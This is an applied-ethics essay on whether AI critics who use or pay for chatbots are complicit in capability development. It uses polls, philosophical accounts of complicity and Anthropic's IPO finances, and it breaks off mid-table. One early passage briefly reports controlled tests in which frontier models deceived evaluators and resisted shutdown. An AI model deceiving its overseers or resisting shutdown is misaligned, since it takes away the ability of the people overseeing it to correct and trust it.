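# Using AI Tools While Opposing AI Capability Development: Individual Responsibility and Complicity

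## The question and the people who face it

Many people who think that building ever more powerful artificial intelligence is dangerous use AI products, some of them every day. Whether this makes them partly responsible for the development they oppose is a question in applied ethics, similar to older questions about buying from sweatshops or working for an arms maker.

A policy analyst at a small think tank, for example, might sign an open letter asking governments to pause frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. She might also pay about $20 a month for a chatbot from one of the companies she wants to stop, and use it to draft her briefings, including those in favour of the pause. If a colleague asked how the two fit together, she could reply that her $20 changes nothing, that she does not share the company's goals, or that everyone in her line of work now uses these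 tools and she would fall behind without them. All three replies may be true, but each answers a different question.

She opposes capability development, meaning work and spending aimed at producing more powerful AI systems. The term doesn't cover making existing systems safer or applying them to tax forms. Much capability development happens inside a few frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which also sell the chatbots.

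### Why some people oppose capability development

One fear is loss of control, where developers might build systems that pursue unintended aims and that nobody can correct or switch off. Another is misuse, since a model that helps chemists can also help someone make poison. Competition between companies and between countries underlies both fears, because anyone worried about a rival has a reason to press on before the safeguards are ready.

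The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), which presents a poll of American voters, cites supporters of regulation who point to controlled tests in which frontier models deceived their evaluators and resisted shutdown. They add that the capabilities that now speed up drug discovery also make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier to carry out or develop. These tests do not show that AI systems in the world are uncontrollable, and much of the dispute is about how well they predict that outcome. The report also describes the response from opponents of early regulation, who argue that AI lets small businesses work at a scale once possible only for large firms, and that premature rules would sacrifice such gains and let China gain ground.

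Anyone persuaded by that answer faces no dilemma about the subscription. In *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, Denkenberger (2025) surveyed readers of the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. One respondent, Matthew Barnett, thinks existing AI systems are no riskier than smartphones. He voted for neither regulation nor subsidy at present, and thought it fine to take a job advancing capabilities at one of the less safe companies. The question is for people who already worry about AI, so it barely arises for him.

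Opponents of AI capability development disagree about what should be done. Of the 39 people who voted on policy in Denkenberger's poll, 13% wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that matches people at most mental work), 26% wanted some kind of pause now, 21% wanted a pause only if a particular event happened or a threshold was reached, and 31% preferred other regulation. These differences matter for the analyst's problem because someone who would pause only after a disaster doesn't yet object to most of what the companies are doing, and so has less to be complicit in.

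Denkenberger's reasoning in the comments shows how such a position can depend on estimates. Suppose that causes other than AI carry a 0.1% risk each year of ending humanity or ruining its future for good, and that advanced AI built today would carry a 10% risk. Waiting ten years would then add about one percentage point of risk from those other causes, so the delay is worthwhile only if safety work in that decade brings the risk from AI below 9%. This assumes that advanced AI would end the other risks. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, doubted this, since widely available AI might make biological weapons easier to build.

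### How many people are in this position

Nobody has counted the people who use AI tools while opposing AI capability development, but surveys allow a rough minimum for a wider group, those who use AI and think it is advancing too quickly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults. 49% said they use AI chatbots, and 63% said AI is advancing too quickly, while 2% said too slowly. Because 49% and 63% add up to 112%, at least 12% of US adults must be in both groups, sampling error aside. If use and opinion were unrelated, the overlap would be about 31%.

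The minimum overlap between people who use AI and people who object to its pace is larger among young adults. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots and that at least 61% of every age group think AI is moving too fast, so at least 27% of adults under 30 fall into both groups. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 adult citizens, reports that 48% think US companies invest too much in AI and about 63% use AI tools at least occasionally, so at least about 11% fall into both groups.

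These figures measure unease about AI, which people feel for many reasons. In the February survey, 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and a person can think the pace is too fast for that reason without considering loss of control. The analyst belongs to a smaller group of unknown size.

Not everyone who avoids chatbots does so on principle. Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) lists lack of interest and concerns about privacy and accuracy among the common reasons. Avoiding AI completely is also harder than it sounds. Sixty percent of adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they did.

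### Money, data, publicity and labour

A chatbot runs on a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. To train the model, the developer passes enormous amounts of text and other data through it on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the weights step by step until the output improves. Running the model afterwards does not change the weights. When the analyst asks for a summary of a bill, the company's computers pass her text through a finished model, and her request does not make that model more capable. Her use can still affect the next model through any of four channels.

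The most obvious channel is money. Part of her fee pays for running the model for her, and the rest can go towards training its successor. The revenue also gives investors a reason to invest more. Buying shares in the company belongs to this channel too, although an investor stands to gain from the company's success in a way that a customer does not.

Her data is a separate contribution from her money. A company may keep users' conversations and train later models on them, depending on its terms and the user's settings. In *How can I use AI without increasing AI risk?*, a thread on the LessWrong forum from the time of GPT-4, one reply recommends switching off the chat history or telling the company not to use the data, and treats the fee separately, as helping the company's bottom line. The same reply points out how much training data the web already holds, so a single user's conversations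 add very little. They might matter more if companies valued records of people at work over ordinary web text.

Publicity is the easiest channel to overlook. The analyst recommends the chatbot to a colleague, or mentions in a meeting that it drafted the first page. Because she is a known critic, her reliance on the product advertises it better than an enthusiast's would. She also counts as a user, and user numbers help a company win customers and investors whether or not the users pay. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, compared with 18% in 2023, though Pew changed the wording of the question this year.

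Labour means a person's working time and skill, whether in a job at a frontier AI company or in research elsewhere that such companies can use. A gifted engineer may be much harder to replace than a subscriber, so one person's labour can plausibly matter far more than one person's fee. People who worry about AI disagree sharply about capability work. In the EA Forum thread *Agrippa's Shortform*, one participant describes a view others had defended, that gaining one safety researcher is worth tolerating five capability researchers. The participant accepts that this view may be right but still finds it unsettling that a community so worried about AI treats capability research as an ordinary job.

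Using an AI tool doesn't always benefit its developer through every channel. A user with a free account pays no fee but still provides data and publicity. With an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained weights, the analyst could download the model and run it on her own machine. The developer would then receive no payment from her and see nothing she typed, though it would still have one more user to cite.

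### Three questions that people run together

Her first reply to the colleague, that $20 changes nothing, is about difference-making, that is, whether the outcome would have been better or come later without her act. Many people think this settles the matter. A columnist quoted on the weblog Big Medium tells readers who are angry at the AI companies that one person's decision to use the tools won't make a huge difference to those companies, and advises them to put their anger into organised politics instead. Philosophers call the general form of this argument the inefficacy objection. It is strongest for a single subscription, which adds at most a tiny share to a very large company's revenue, and much weaker for labour.

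But a person can share the blame for a wrong that would have happened without her. The tenth man in a mob of ten may make no difference to the outcome, but few would call him innocent. This is the question of complicity, which is responsibility for contributing to, or taking part in, a wrong that someone else commits. Her second reply is that she does not want what the company wants. Whether that helps her depends on the account of complicity, since some accounts emphasize the contributor's purpose and others emphasize what she knew and how much she contributed.

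The third reply, about falling behind, appeals to the burden of giving up the tools. That burden bears on what anyone may reasonably ask of her, which remains an open question whatever the answers about effect and complicity. Pew's February survey found that 38% of employed Americans use chatbots for tasks at work, and some of them have an employer who expects it. A demand that would inconvenience one person for an evening may cause another to lose a job. Cautious use is a middle option between carrying on as before and abstaining. It means choosing tools and settings so that less money, data, publicity or labour reaches capability development. Switching off the use of her conversations for training would take the analyst a minute, and it is hard to see why she should refuse, even if the effect is close to nil.

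Arguments go wrong when people treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. In *Cancelling GPT subscription*, an EA Forum discussion, one commenter argues that people in the movement do valuable work and so should keep a tool that makes them more productive, and suggests that they donate to AI safety to offset what they pay OpenAI. If the benefits outweigh the harm, that answers the worry about effects. But someone who thinks that paying OpenAI means taking part in a wrong will want a further argument, because doing good elsewhere does not obviously cancel participation.

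### Where worried people draw the line

Alongside the policy question, Denkenberger asked EA Forum readers in August 2025 which personal actions are acceptable, and 27 people voted. The eleven positions ranged from "ok" to do capability work at a less safe lab (AI company) to the view that only working on or donating to a pause is acceptable. Positions in between covered investing, paying for AI, and using it for free. The head counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

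| View | Share | Voters out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Not okay to use AI at all | about 7% | 2 |
| Not okay to pay for AI | about 15% | 4 |
| Not okay to invest in AI companies | 26% | 7 |
| Okay to take some kind of job at an AI lab | 67–74% | 18–20 |

About half of the voters who accepted a lab job also accepted capability work, and the rest accepted only safety work. The rows overlap because a voter who rejects all use also rejects paying.

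The figure for investing is probably too low. Each voter picked one point on a line that placed lab jobs beyond investing, so anyone who accepted a lab job also counted as accepting investing. One commenter, Jason, thought a safety job at a safer lab was fine but investing was not, a coherent view that the scale could not record. Denkenberger had warned that the order would not suit everyone and that some voters would have to average their views.

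*Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, the companion poll on LessWrong, avoided the problem by putting each position in a separate comment for readers to agree or disagree with. About 30 people voted. They agreed fairly strongly that paying for AI is okay, that investing in it is not, and that safety jobs are okay at both safer and less safe labs. The policy they supported most was a global pause now, so the analyst, with her signature and her subscription, would not have been unusual among them. They gave almost no support to a pause by one country alone. Perhaps they see as little point in one customer stopping alone, though nobody asked them for their reasons.

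Samples like these can show that some people hold a position, but they are far too small to measure how common it is. Even a random sample of 27 people would leave the true share who object to paying anywhere between about 6% and 32%, and these voters were readers of two forums who chose to answer a poll about AI. The wording also matters because, as Jason noted, "ok to" means permissible, which is a lower bar than best. Denkenberger suggested this as one possible reason voters were more lenient about personal conduct than about policy.

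Larger and later surveys have covered policy preferences and general attitudes instead of the personal question. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. A June survey of 3,488 adults by Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The general survey of LessWrong readers would have been a natural place to put the personal question to more people. When *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) appeared, a reader asked why it had nothing on language models and proposed, among other things, asking people how much they pay for them. The organiser replied that the previous year's questions on the subject had been cut to shorten the form.

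## What makes someone complicit: a bomber crew and a refugee camp

The analyst's second reply to her colleague was that she does not want what the company wants. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters to whether she is complicit. Most of the disagreement shows up in two cases, the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945 and the refugee camps that grew up around Rwanda after the 1994 genocide.

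### Dresden

The bombing of Dresden is central to *Complicity* (2000), a book by Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher at Berkeley. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post by someone who knows him well, repeats the figures from a talk on the book: 1,000 planes, 8,000 crewmen, many thousands more people in planning and support, and about 35,000 civilians dead. A commission of historians reported in 2010 that no more than 25,000 had died. Kutz thinks the raid had no military value. Some historians would dispute that, but his argument requires only that the raid was wrong.

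If 999 planes had flown instead of 1,000, just as many people would have died. Each crewman can therefore truthfully tell the survivors that he made no difference and could not have prevented the fire. On the common-sense view, people are responsible only for harms that they made a difference to and could control, so no ordinary crewman is responsible for Dresden. Kutz thinks this view must be mistaken. Under his Complicity Principle, someone who intentionally participates in a wrong that others commit is responsible for what they do and for what they all do together, regardless of how much difference she made herself.

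Participating in this sense means doing one's share of something a group is doing, with or without enthusiasm. A navigator who dreads the raid but plots the course anyway is doing his share, so "I didn't want this" would not excuse him. According to the blog post, probably no one should accuse the crewmen of homicide, but they owe something that a person who spent the war at home in Iowa does not: regret, memory, self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany afterwards.

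The crewman may have helped to burn the city even if, as his defence claims, it would have burned without him. If two people set fire to opposite ends of a barn, and either fire would have been enough to destroy it, it would be odd to conclude that neither of them burned it down. The crewman's bombs also hit particular streets at particular times, and without them the fire would have spread a little differently. So someone could agree with Kutz that the crewman is accountable and still think he is accountable partly because he helped cause the fire.

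*Christopher Kutz on Complicity* also raises a case that gives us reason not to dismiss causation as a basis for complicity too quickly. Nearly everyone on the Washington Beltway drives too fast, and people die as a result, but one driver who slowed down alone would make the road slightly more dangerous. The drivers have no common plan, so if their causal role in the traffic doesn't connect them to the deaths either, it is hard to see what does.

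The Complicity Principle does not easily apply to the analyst. Engineers, chip buyers and managers each do a share of training the next model. The company relies on her fee, but she doesn't pay it as her share of a joint effort, and she would be just as content if the company spent the money on something else. A shareholder is closer to being a participant, and according to the post, buying stock in a company whose negligence kills people is the buyer's moral problem even if he had no reason to know about it. Still, this does not clear the analyst completely. If Kutz's theory covers her at all, it does so in *Problematic Accountability*, a later chapter of the same book, which deals with people who aid a wrong without intending to promote it and with harms that many people cause without acting together.

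### A fund with hundreds of small donors

She looks more like someone who gave a small sum to a bad cause than like a navigator. In *Complicity*, a handbook chapter that shares its title with Kutz's book, Bazargan-Forward (2017) imagines a villain who asks a city's criminals for donations to hire a hitman. Hundreds of small donations arrive, far more than the villain needs. Any one of them might go unused, yet each donor seems liable for the murder.

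Bazargan-Forward explains this in terms of a promise. When the villain asks for money for a stated purpose, she in effect promises to use it for that purpose, and each donor accepts the promise by paying. She then acts as the donors' agent, and people can be liable for what their agents do for them, whether or not they caused it. His evidence for the promise is that the donors would have a complaint against the villain if she spent the fund on something completely different.

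The same test applies to a subscription. If the company stopped training new models tomorrow and spent the analyst's $20 on running the old one, or on something unrelated, she would have no complaint, because she bought a service and is getting it. By this test, she has not made the company her agent in building anything. A customer who paid for a year in advance because the company promised a much stronger model by spring would have a complaint, so perhaps he has made the company his agent in a weak way. Bazargan-Forward treats the relation as a matter of degree, stronger when the agreement is formal, when more is at stake, and when the two sides think of one as acting for the other. An investor who funds a company specifically for its next training run fits this description much better than either customer.

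### The camps

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) consider a person who, unlike Kutz's bomber, does good work and through it helps people who are doing something terrible. Chiara Lepora is a doctor with the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin is a political philosopher.

More than two million people fled Rwanda during and after the genocide. The defeated army and the militias that had carried out the killing fled with them and took control of many camps. They diverted aid, trained recruits and killed opponents. Lepora and Goodin single out the wrong of using the refugees as a human shield so that the killers could escape punishment. Philosophers call whoever commits the main wrong the principal, and here the principals were the leaders of the army and militias.

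The aid agencies brought food, clean water and medicine, and to distribute them they had to deal with the men who ran the camps. The UN refugee agency asked those leaders to compile the lists of people entitled to food, which made it easy for the leaders to steal food. When security got worse, the agency hired 300 people with powers of arrest and let a camp leader choose them.

Lepora and Goodin conclude that these agencies were complicit, because their supplies sustained the camps and strengthened the leaders, and the agencies knew this or should have known it. They were not principals, since they had not planned the abuse or used anyone as a shield. *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a journal précis of the book, defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. This includes potential contributors such as a back-up assassin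 who never has to fire. Someone who merely forgives a wrong wholly in the past is not complicit, however distasteful his forgiveness may be, because he has contributed nothing to it.

By this definition the Dresden crewman isn't complicit either. Dropping the bombs was part of the wrong itself, so he is one of several principals, which is worse than being an accomplice. Kutz, and Lepora and Goodin, are therefore partly using "complicit" for two different kinds of people, and both views can condemn the crewman. The views differ on people who share in a project but contribute nothing to it, and on people like the analyst, who contribute to a project they have no part in.

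An agency could be complicit and still be right to stay. Lepora and Goodin think that at the height of the cholera epidemic, the good of medical help outweighed the wrong of strengthening the militias. At other times it might not have, and then an agency ought to refuse. Even the sections of Médecins Sans Frontières disagreed. The French section left in late 1994, while others stayed for a while.

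This account deliberately sets a low threshold for complicity. As a reviewer explains in *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, the aim is to make people notice early that they have "a case to answer", before they are too involved to leave. The reviewer expects some readers to find the result too liberal or too consequentialist. *Complicity and Moral Accountability* (Mellema, 2016) takes the stricter view that the contributing action that makes someone an accomplice is always blameworthy. That view is hard to apply to a doctor in a cholera ward, because it is unclear what she should have done instead. But if complicity can be justified, everyone will be tempted to find a justification. To justify using the tool, the analyst would have to show that her briefings do some good that she couldn't do nearly as well without it.

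### The formula

Lepora and Goodin make blame for an act of complicity depend on four things: how bad the principal wrong is, how far the contributor is responsible for her act, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an essay that summarises the book, gives the algebra:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

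She is responsible only if she acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing, and knew that what she contributed to was wrong. Knowledge includes what she could and should have known. If any of the three conditions is missing, she bears no blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but bears no blame for it. How much someone contributes depends on, among other things, how essential the act was, how close it was to the wrong in the chain of causes, and whether anyone could undo it.

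How bad a wrong is doesn't depend on how much the wrongdoer is to blame. Lepora and Goodin describe a man, Sam, who forces another, Jim, to shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse deed, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. So if capability development is wrong, the analyst doesn't help her case by pointing out that the people at the company are sincere and well-meaning. Their good intentions might reduce their blame, but they wouldn't make what she contributes to any less bad.

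As an invented example, suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1. The wrong is grave (0.9), the analyst is fully responsible (1), her contribution is tiny (0.0001), and she shares none of the company's purpose (0). Her blame is 0.00009. Another subscriber pays the same fee because he wants the company to build more powerful systems. If his shared purpose is 0.3 and the other factors are unchanged, his blame is 0.30009. When contributions are this small, blame under the formula depends almost entirely on shared purpose.

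That result would favor the analyst, but the formula may exaggerate it. The second half of the sum leaves out how bad the wrongdoing is, so sharing a shoplifter's aims would add as much blame as sharing a murderer's to the same degree. It also leaves out the size of the contribution, so an enthusiast who sends $20 would get almost as much blame as an equally enthusiastic engineer who spends five years on the work. It seems better to use the formula as a list of things to consider than to calculate blame with it.

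Under the knowledge condition, if capability development is wrong, the customers who oppose it have the weakest excuse. A student who has never come across the arguments about AI risk, and has had no particular reason to, may not be responsible at all. The analyst has written briefings on the subject and so can't claim ignorance.

### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic moral theologians worked on this problem long before the philosophers did. In the eighteenth century, Alphonsus Liguori distinguished formal cooperation, in which the helper joins in the wrongdoer's bad will, from material cooperation, in which she contributes to the bad act without willing it. Formal cooperation is always wrong, but material cooperation may be permissible if the helper's act is acceptable in itself and she has a good enough reason for it.

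The more serious the wrong and the closer the help comes to it, the better the reason for helping must be. A man who hands a burglar a crowbar at the window cooperates proximately, while the factory worker who made the crowbar cooperates remotely, if at all, and needs hardly any reason beyond earning his living.

In December 2020, the Vatican's doctrinal office applied the distinction to Covid-19 vaccines whose makers had used cell lines derived from abortions decades earlier. It judged that Catholics could take these vaccines when no ethically irreproachable one was available, because their cooperation in the abortions was remote and the disease was a serious danger. It said that taking the vaccine should not imply approval of abortion, and it urged companies and governments to provide alternatives.

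This ruling helps the analyst. Her cooperation is material, because her aim is to get a draft edited, and fairly remote, because many people make many decisions between her payment and a training run. If the tool is of real use, she would not need an emergency to justify her cooperation. But her reason is weaker if a tool unconnected to frontier development would do the job. She should also avoid appearing to approve of that development, which is difficult for a known critic who is also a satisfied customer. Theologians use "scandal" to mean leading others into wrongdoing by one's example, and the term covers much of what falls under publicity.

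Julia Driver's essay "Individual Consumption and Moral Complicity" (2015) is about a more ordinary case, buying meat to eat. One version of the inefficacy objection is that a single shopper's purchase may not change how many animals the industry kills. Driver considers whether the shopper might still be complicit in a wrongful practice.

An argument of that kind would apply even if the analyst used the chatbot for free. A meat eater consumes something that was supposedly wrong to produce, and the analyst does too, in a way, if training last year's model was already wrong. But if she objects only to training the next, more dangerous model, the chatbot she uses today isn't the product of that wrong, and the comparison with meat is weaker. She would have to decide which of these she believes. Many people who worry about AI think the existing models are tolerable but the coming ones are not.

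### Is it enough to know where the money goes?

Lawyers are as divided over this as philosophers. Bazargan-Forward describes three positions in Anglo-American criminal law. The first, which he traces to Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Peoni* (1938), is that an accomplice must have the purpose that the crime succeed. Peoni had sold counterfeit notes to a man who resold them, and Hand declined to treat him as an accomplice to the final buyer's crime, although Peoni must have known that the notes would change hands again. The second position requires only knowledge that one's act will enable the crime. On the third, the requirement varies with the crime.

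Lepora and Goodin think that knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough to make someone morally complicit, even if they don't intend the wrong. One argument for this view is that we wouldn't excuse a shopkeeper who sold a man rope after hearing whom he planned to strangle with it, even if the shopkeeper only wanted the money.

The obvious objection is that if knowing contribution is sufficient, everybody is complicit in almost everything, and the accusation loses its force. Taxpayers know that their government does some wrong things, and most people who own a phone have read something about the mines. Lepora and Goodin can answer that complicity comes in degrees, and that most of this is complicity of a very low degree. That seems right, but it leaves open how low the analyst's degree is. Unlike the shopkeeper, who knows about a particular rope and a particular victim, the analyst knows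 only that some unknown part of a very large revenue goes into training, and that one result might, some years from now, be a disaster.

She told her colleague that she doesn't share the company's purpose, and this month she wants a draft edited. But she may have chosen this chatbot because it runs the newest model, and she may switch to a rival as soon as the rival's is better. In that case she is rewarding the capability development she opposes, even if that isn't her aim. She could test her claim by asking herself how she would feel if the company cancelled its next model. If part of her would be sorry because she wanted its help with her footnotes, then her purpose overlaps with the company's more than she told her colleague.

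The accounts lead to different verdicts on three people who each pay the same company $20, assuming for now that what the company does is wrong.

| Customer | Taking part in a joint act | Making the company one's agent | Contributing knowingly | Formal or material cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants drafts edited, and knows about the dispute | Takes no part, though she may facilitate | No | Slightly complicit, perhaps with justification | Material and remote, so permissible with a good enough reason |
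| Pays in order to help build stronger models | Plausibly takes part | Weakly, if the company asks for money on those terms | Complicit, and more to blame | Formal, so wrong |
| Has never heard of the dispute and had no reason to | Takes no part | No | No blame | Material, without fault |

Under all the accounts, the customer who has never heard of the dispute is not complicit. The enthusiast probably is, though some accounts support this more firmly than others. The accounts differ on the analyst. If complicity requires her to do a share of the work or make the company her agent, she is probably not complicit. If knowing contribution is enough, she has something to justify, though not very much.

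### When the wrong is only a risk

Dresden burned, and the militias used the refugees as a shield, so in both cases there was a wrong for someone to be complicit in. The disaster that opponents of capability development fear has not happened and may never happen, and informed people disagree about how likely it is. So it isn't obvious that there is any wrong for users of AI tools to be complicit in.

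If AI capability development is reckless, meaning roughly that the companies knowingly take a large risk they cannot justify, then it is wrong even if no disaster follows. A driver who takes a blind bend at ninety miles an hour acts wrongly even if the road turns out to be empty, and a passenger who paid him to hurry has contributed to that wrong. Similarly, a customer of an AI company could already be complicit in the risk the company is taking.

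It is less clear how to judge the badness of the wrong. Lepora and Goodin describe a scientist who sells the same essential bomb component to two governments, one of which tests its bomb in the middle of an ocean while the other drops it on civilians. They say that, other things being equal, the sale to the second government is worse. But the scientist may not know when he makes the sales which government will do what. If he could foresee a one-in-ten chance of a massacre, the badness in the formula might be that of the massacre, a tenth of it, or the badness of gambling with people's lives. The last seems best, because the gamble is what he is helping with at the time. The choice may matter less for AI than it seems, because with eight billion people alive, even a 10% chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 million expected deaths.

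Philosophers have written less on this than one might expect. Bazargan-Forward discusses a man who asks a friend to commit a murder and correctly estimates a 60% chance that the friend will do it. The man is liable, just as he would be if he had built a killing machine that worked 60% of the time. But the victim in this example dies. Bazargan-Forward leaves open whether someone can be complicit through an agent in a wrong she foresees but does not intend, and whether she is liable for helping an attempt that fails. Subscribing to a company that takes a reckless risk but happens to cause no harm would raise questions similar to both.

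Anyone who alleges recklessness also has to say who is being reckless. Several companies are racing, and each can make the crewman's excuse that the others would go ahead without it. Kutz's answer to the crewman doesn't apply well here, because the companies are competing rather than acting together. It is simpler to treat each company as the principal in its own risk-taking. One company may then be reckless while another is not, and a customer who has chosen the more careful one bears less blame.

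If the development is instead permissible, there is no wrong to be complicit in. *How Reasons Make Law*, an article in legal philosophy, notes in passing that an objection based on complicity assumes the acts are wrong, and that if they are good, a person should want to be "complicit" in them. Permissible acts can still be dangerous. A government might build a dam after proper studies and public consent, knowing there is a small chance it will burst. If it does, the firm that supplied the cement has contributed to a misfortune but not to a wrong. Someone could similarly think that AI companies are making a terrible mistake in good faith and with reasonable care, and campaign to stop them without having to justify her subscription to their products.

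The analyst, though, believes that the development is wrong. If she is mistaken, she is like someone who buys a bicycle from its owner, believing he stole it. There was no theft for her to be complicit in. She has still shown what she is willing to do, but that bears more on integrity, in the philosopher Bernard Williams's sense, than on complicity.

Many people who worry about AI are not sure whether the companies are acting wrongly. Lepora and Goodin allow ignorance as an excuse, but doubt is different from ignorance. The old moralists held that a hunter who sees something move in the bushes must not shoot if he can't tell whether it is a deer or a man. The same reasoning might seem to imply that anyone in doubt about AI should stop paying for it.

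But the hunter would do the killing himself, and he would lose only a deer by waiting. The analyst is more like someone who sells cartridges in a district where some of the hunters may be careless. Her doubt affects how much justification she needs. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that the company is reckless, she can roughly count her complicity as 40% of what it would be if she were certain. Her complicity was already small, so a modest benefit may outweigh what remains. An engineer on the training run with the same doubt would be discounting a much larger complicity, and would need a far better reason to continue.

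It also matters whether she is unsure how likely a disaster is or how much risk anyone may impose on strangers who haven't agreed to it. Resolving the first doubt can sometimes remove the need to resolve the second. Few people would let a company gamble with everyone's life at odds of one in ten, and few would object at one in a billion, so if she became confident of either figure, she could judge the company without a theory of acceptable risk.

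## A $20 monthly subscription

In the worked example of Lepora and Goodin's formula, the size of the analyst's contribution was a guess. A better estimate has to start from what the company does with her $20. This became easier to work out in October 2026, when Anthropic published its accounts ahead of an initial public offering (IPO). OpenAI has so far filed only confidentially, so suppose she subscribes to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

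### Where the money goes

Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, it spent $2.38 billion on running its models for paying customers. It spent at least $5.93 billion more on computing for training, research and its own use of Claude. The second figure is an estimate, because Anthropic runs all its chips as one pool and doesn't publish how it divides them.

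If her $20 were spent like the average $20, about $2.90 would pay for answering her questions, and about $3.80 would go to marketing and to fees for the firms that resell Claude. At least $7.30 would buy computing for training, research and internal use. The remaining $6 or so would cover staff and everything else. So more than a third of her fee would support the part of the business she objects to, or somewhat less if much of that computing goes to safety research and office work.

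She differs from the average customer because she pays a flat fee, while most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage. If she asks three questions a day, she costs very little to serve, so the company keeps nearly all of her $20. A programmer on a flat-rate plan can use more than $2,000 worth of output at pay-per-use prices, and may well cost the company more than he pays.

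Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. At that pace, her $240 a year is about one part in 280 million of Anthropic's annual revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. On average, each of the five brought in as much revenue as nine million people paying $20 a month.

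Her fee can also attract investment. More revenue tends to increase a company's valuation, which is what investors think the whole company is worth, and a higher valuation lets the company raise more money by selling the same fraction of itself. An AI company will spend much of that money on chips and staff.

In November, Anthropic sold new shares for about $79.4 billion at a price that valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The valuation is about 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace, and the new money equals 5.3% of the valuation. Most of the new money will probably go to computing. Anthropic had already committed to spending about $895.4 billion over the coming years, nearly all of it on computing, and it employed only about 5,300 people.

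Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the $20 she pays this month doesn't affect how many chips arrive this month. At most, it slightly raises the company's forecast of demand and the size of a later order.

### What it would cost to offset the fee

Michael Dickens (2025), in *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, tried to put a number on this path. An LLM is a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. Dickens asks how much a subscriber would have to give to AI safety charities to cancel the harm her fee does, and leaves open whether moral offsetting of this kind is acceptable. His model comes down to one line:

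donation per $1 = revenue multiple × share of valuation raised × (cost of offsetting all the harm ÷ industry spending)

The revenue multiple is how much $1 of revenue adds to the company's valuation. Anthropic's valuation in September 2025 was 36 times its revenue, but Dickens chose a middle value of 7, which is typical for a startup. He thought the rest reflected hopes for future products, and that one more subscription would do little to raise those hopes. He then assumed that companies raise new capital equal to 5–20% of their valuation and spend it.

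He estimated that the industry would spend $66 billion in 2026. He based this on the roughly $63 billion that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had raised in 2025, assuming that the money would last 18 months and that the three companies made up half the industry. Those assumptions give $84 billion, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Dickens trusts the last input, the cost of offsetting all the harm, the least. He puts current spending on AI safety at $30 million to $100 million a year and supposes that 10 to 100 times as much would cancel the harm done by the whole industry, which gives a range of $300 million to $10 billion. He doubts that 100 times as much technical research would suffice by itself, so some of the money would have to go to policy and advocacy.

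Dickens's model compares the industry's total spending directly with the total cost of undoing its effects. This has the advantage that he doesn't need to estimate what share of company spending goes to frontier research or how much each dollar adds to the risk of human extinction, both of which are very hard to determine.

The central case uses the middle of each range. Safety spending of $65 million multiplied by 55 is about $3.6 billion, so offsetting each dollar the industry spends takes about 5.4 cents. With a multiple of 7 and 12.5% of valuation raised, $1 of subscription leads to about 88 cents of extra spending. The donation is therefore 0.88 × 5.4, or about 5 cents per dollar of subscription.

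A high case uses a multiple of 36, 20% of valuation raised and an offset cost of $10 billion. Each dollar of subscription then leads to $7.20 of extra spending, and each dollar of that spending takes about 15 cents to offset, so the donation comes to $1.09 per dollar of subscription.

Dickens ran the model in Squiggle, a programming language that accepts ranges as inputs. The program draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The median result was a donation of 6 cents per dollar, close to the central case above. The mean was 87 cents, or about $17 a month for a $20 subscription.

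The mean and median differ so much because the model multiplies uncertain numbers. When several inputs are high in the same run, the result is very large, but when several are low, the result can't fall below zero. Suppose there were only ten equally likely runs, nine resulting in 6 cents and one in $8.16. The median would be 6 cents and the mean 87 cents, with the single high run accounting for almost all of the mean. In Dickens's model, the mean is not far below the high case worked out above, which puts every input at the top of its range, so some runs must use inputs well beyond those ranges.

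If she wants to cancel the expected harm, she should use the mean, because it includes the small chance of doing a lot of damage. But the mean depends on the extreme inputs, which are the ones people know least about. Dickens chose to donate a dollar for every dollar he spent on Claude, partly because it was a round number.

Several of the inputs are now out of date. At the IPO price, Anthropic was valued at 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue and about 43 times its revenue over the previous twelve months. It raised 5.3% of that valuation, not counting whatever it had raised privately earlier in the year. Its spending in 2026 is on course to reach about $52 billion, nearly as much as Dickens expected the whole industry to spend. If Anthropic accounts for a quarter of frontier spending, which is a guess, the total is around $200 billion.

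| Case | Revenue multiple | Share of valuation raised | Cost of offsetting all harm | Industry spending | Donation per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens's inputs, central | 7 | 12.5% | $3.6bn | $66bn | $0.05 |
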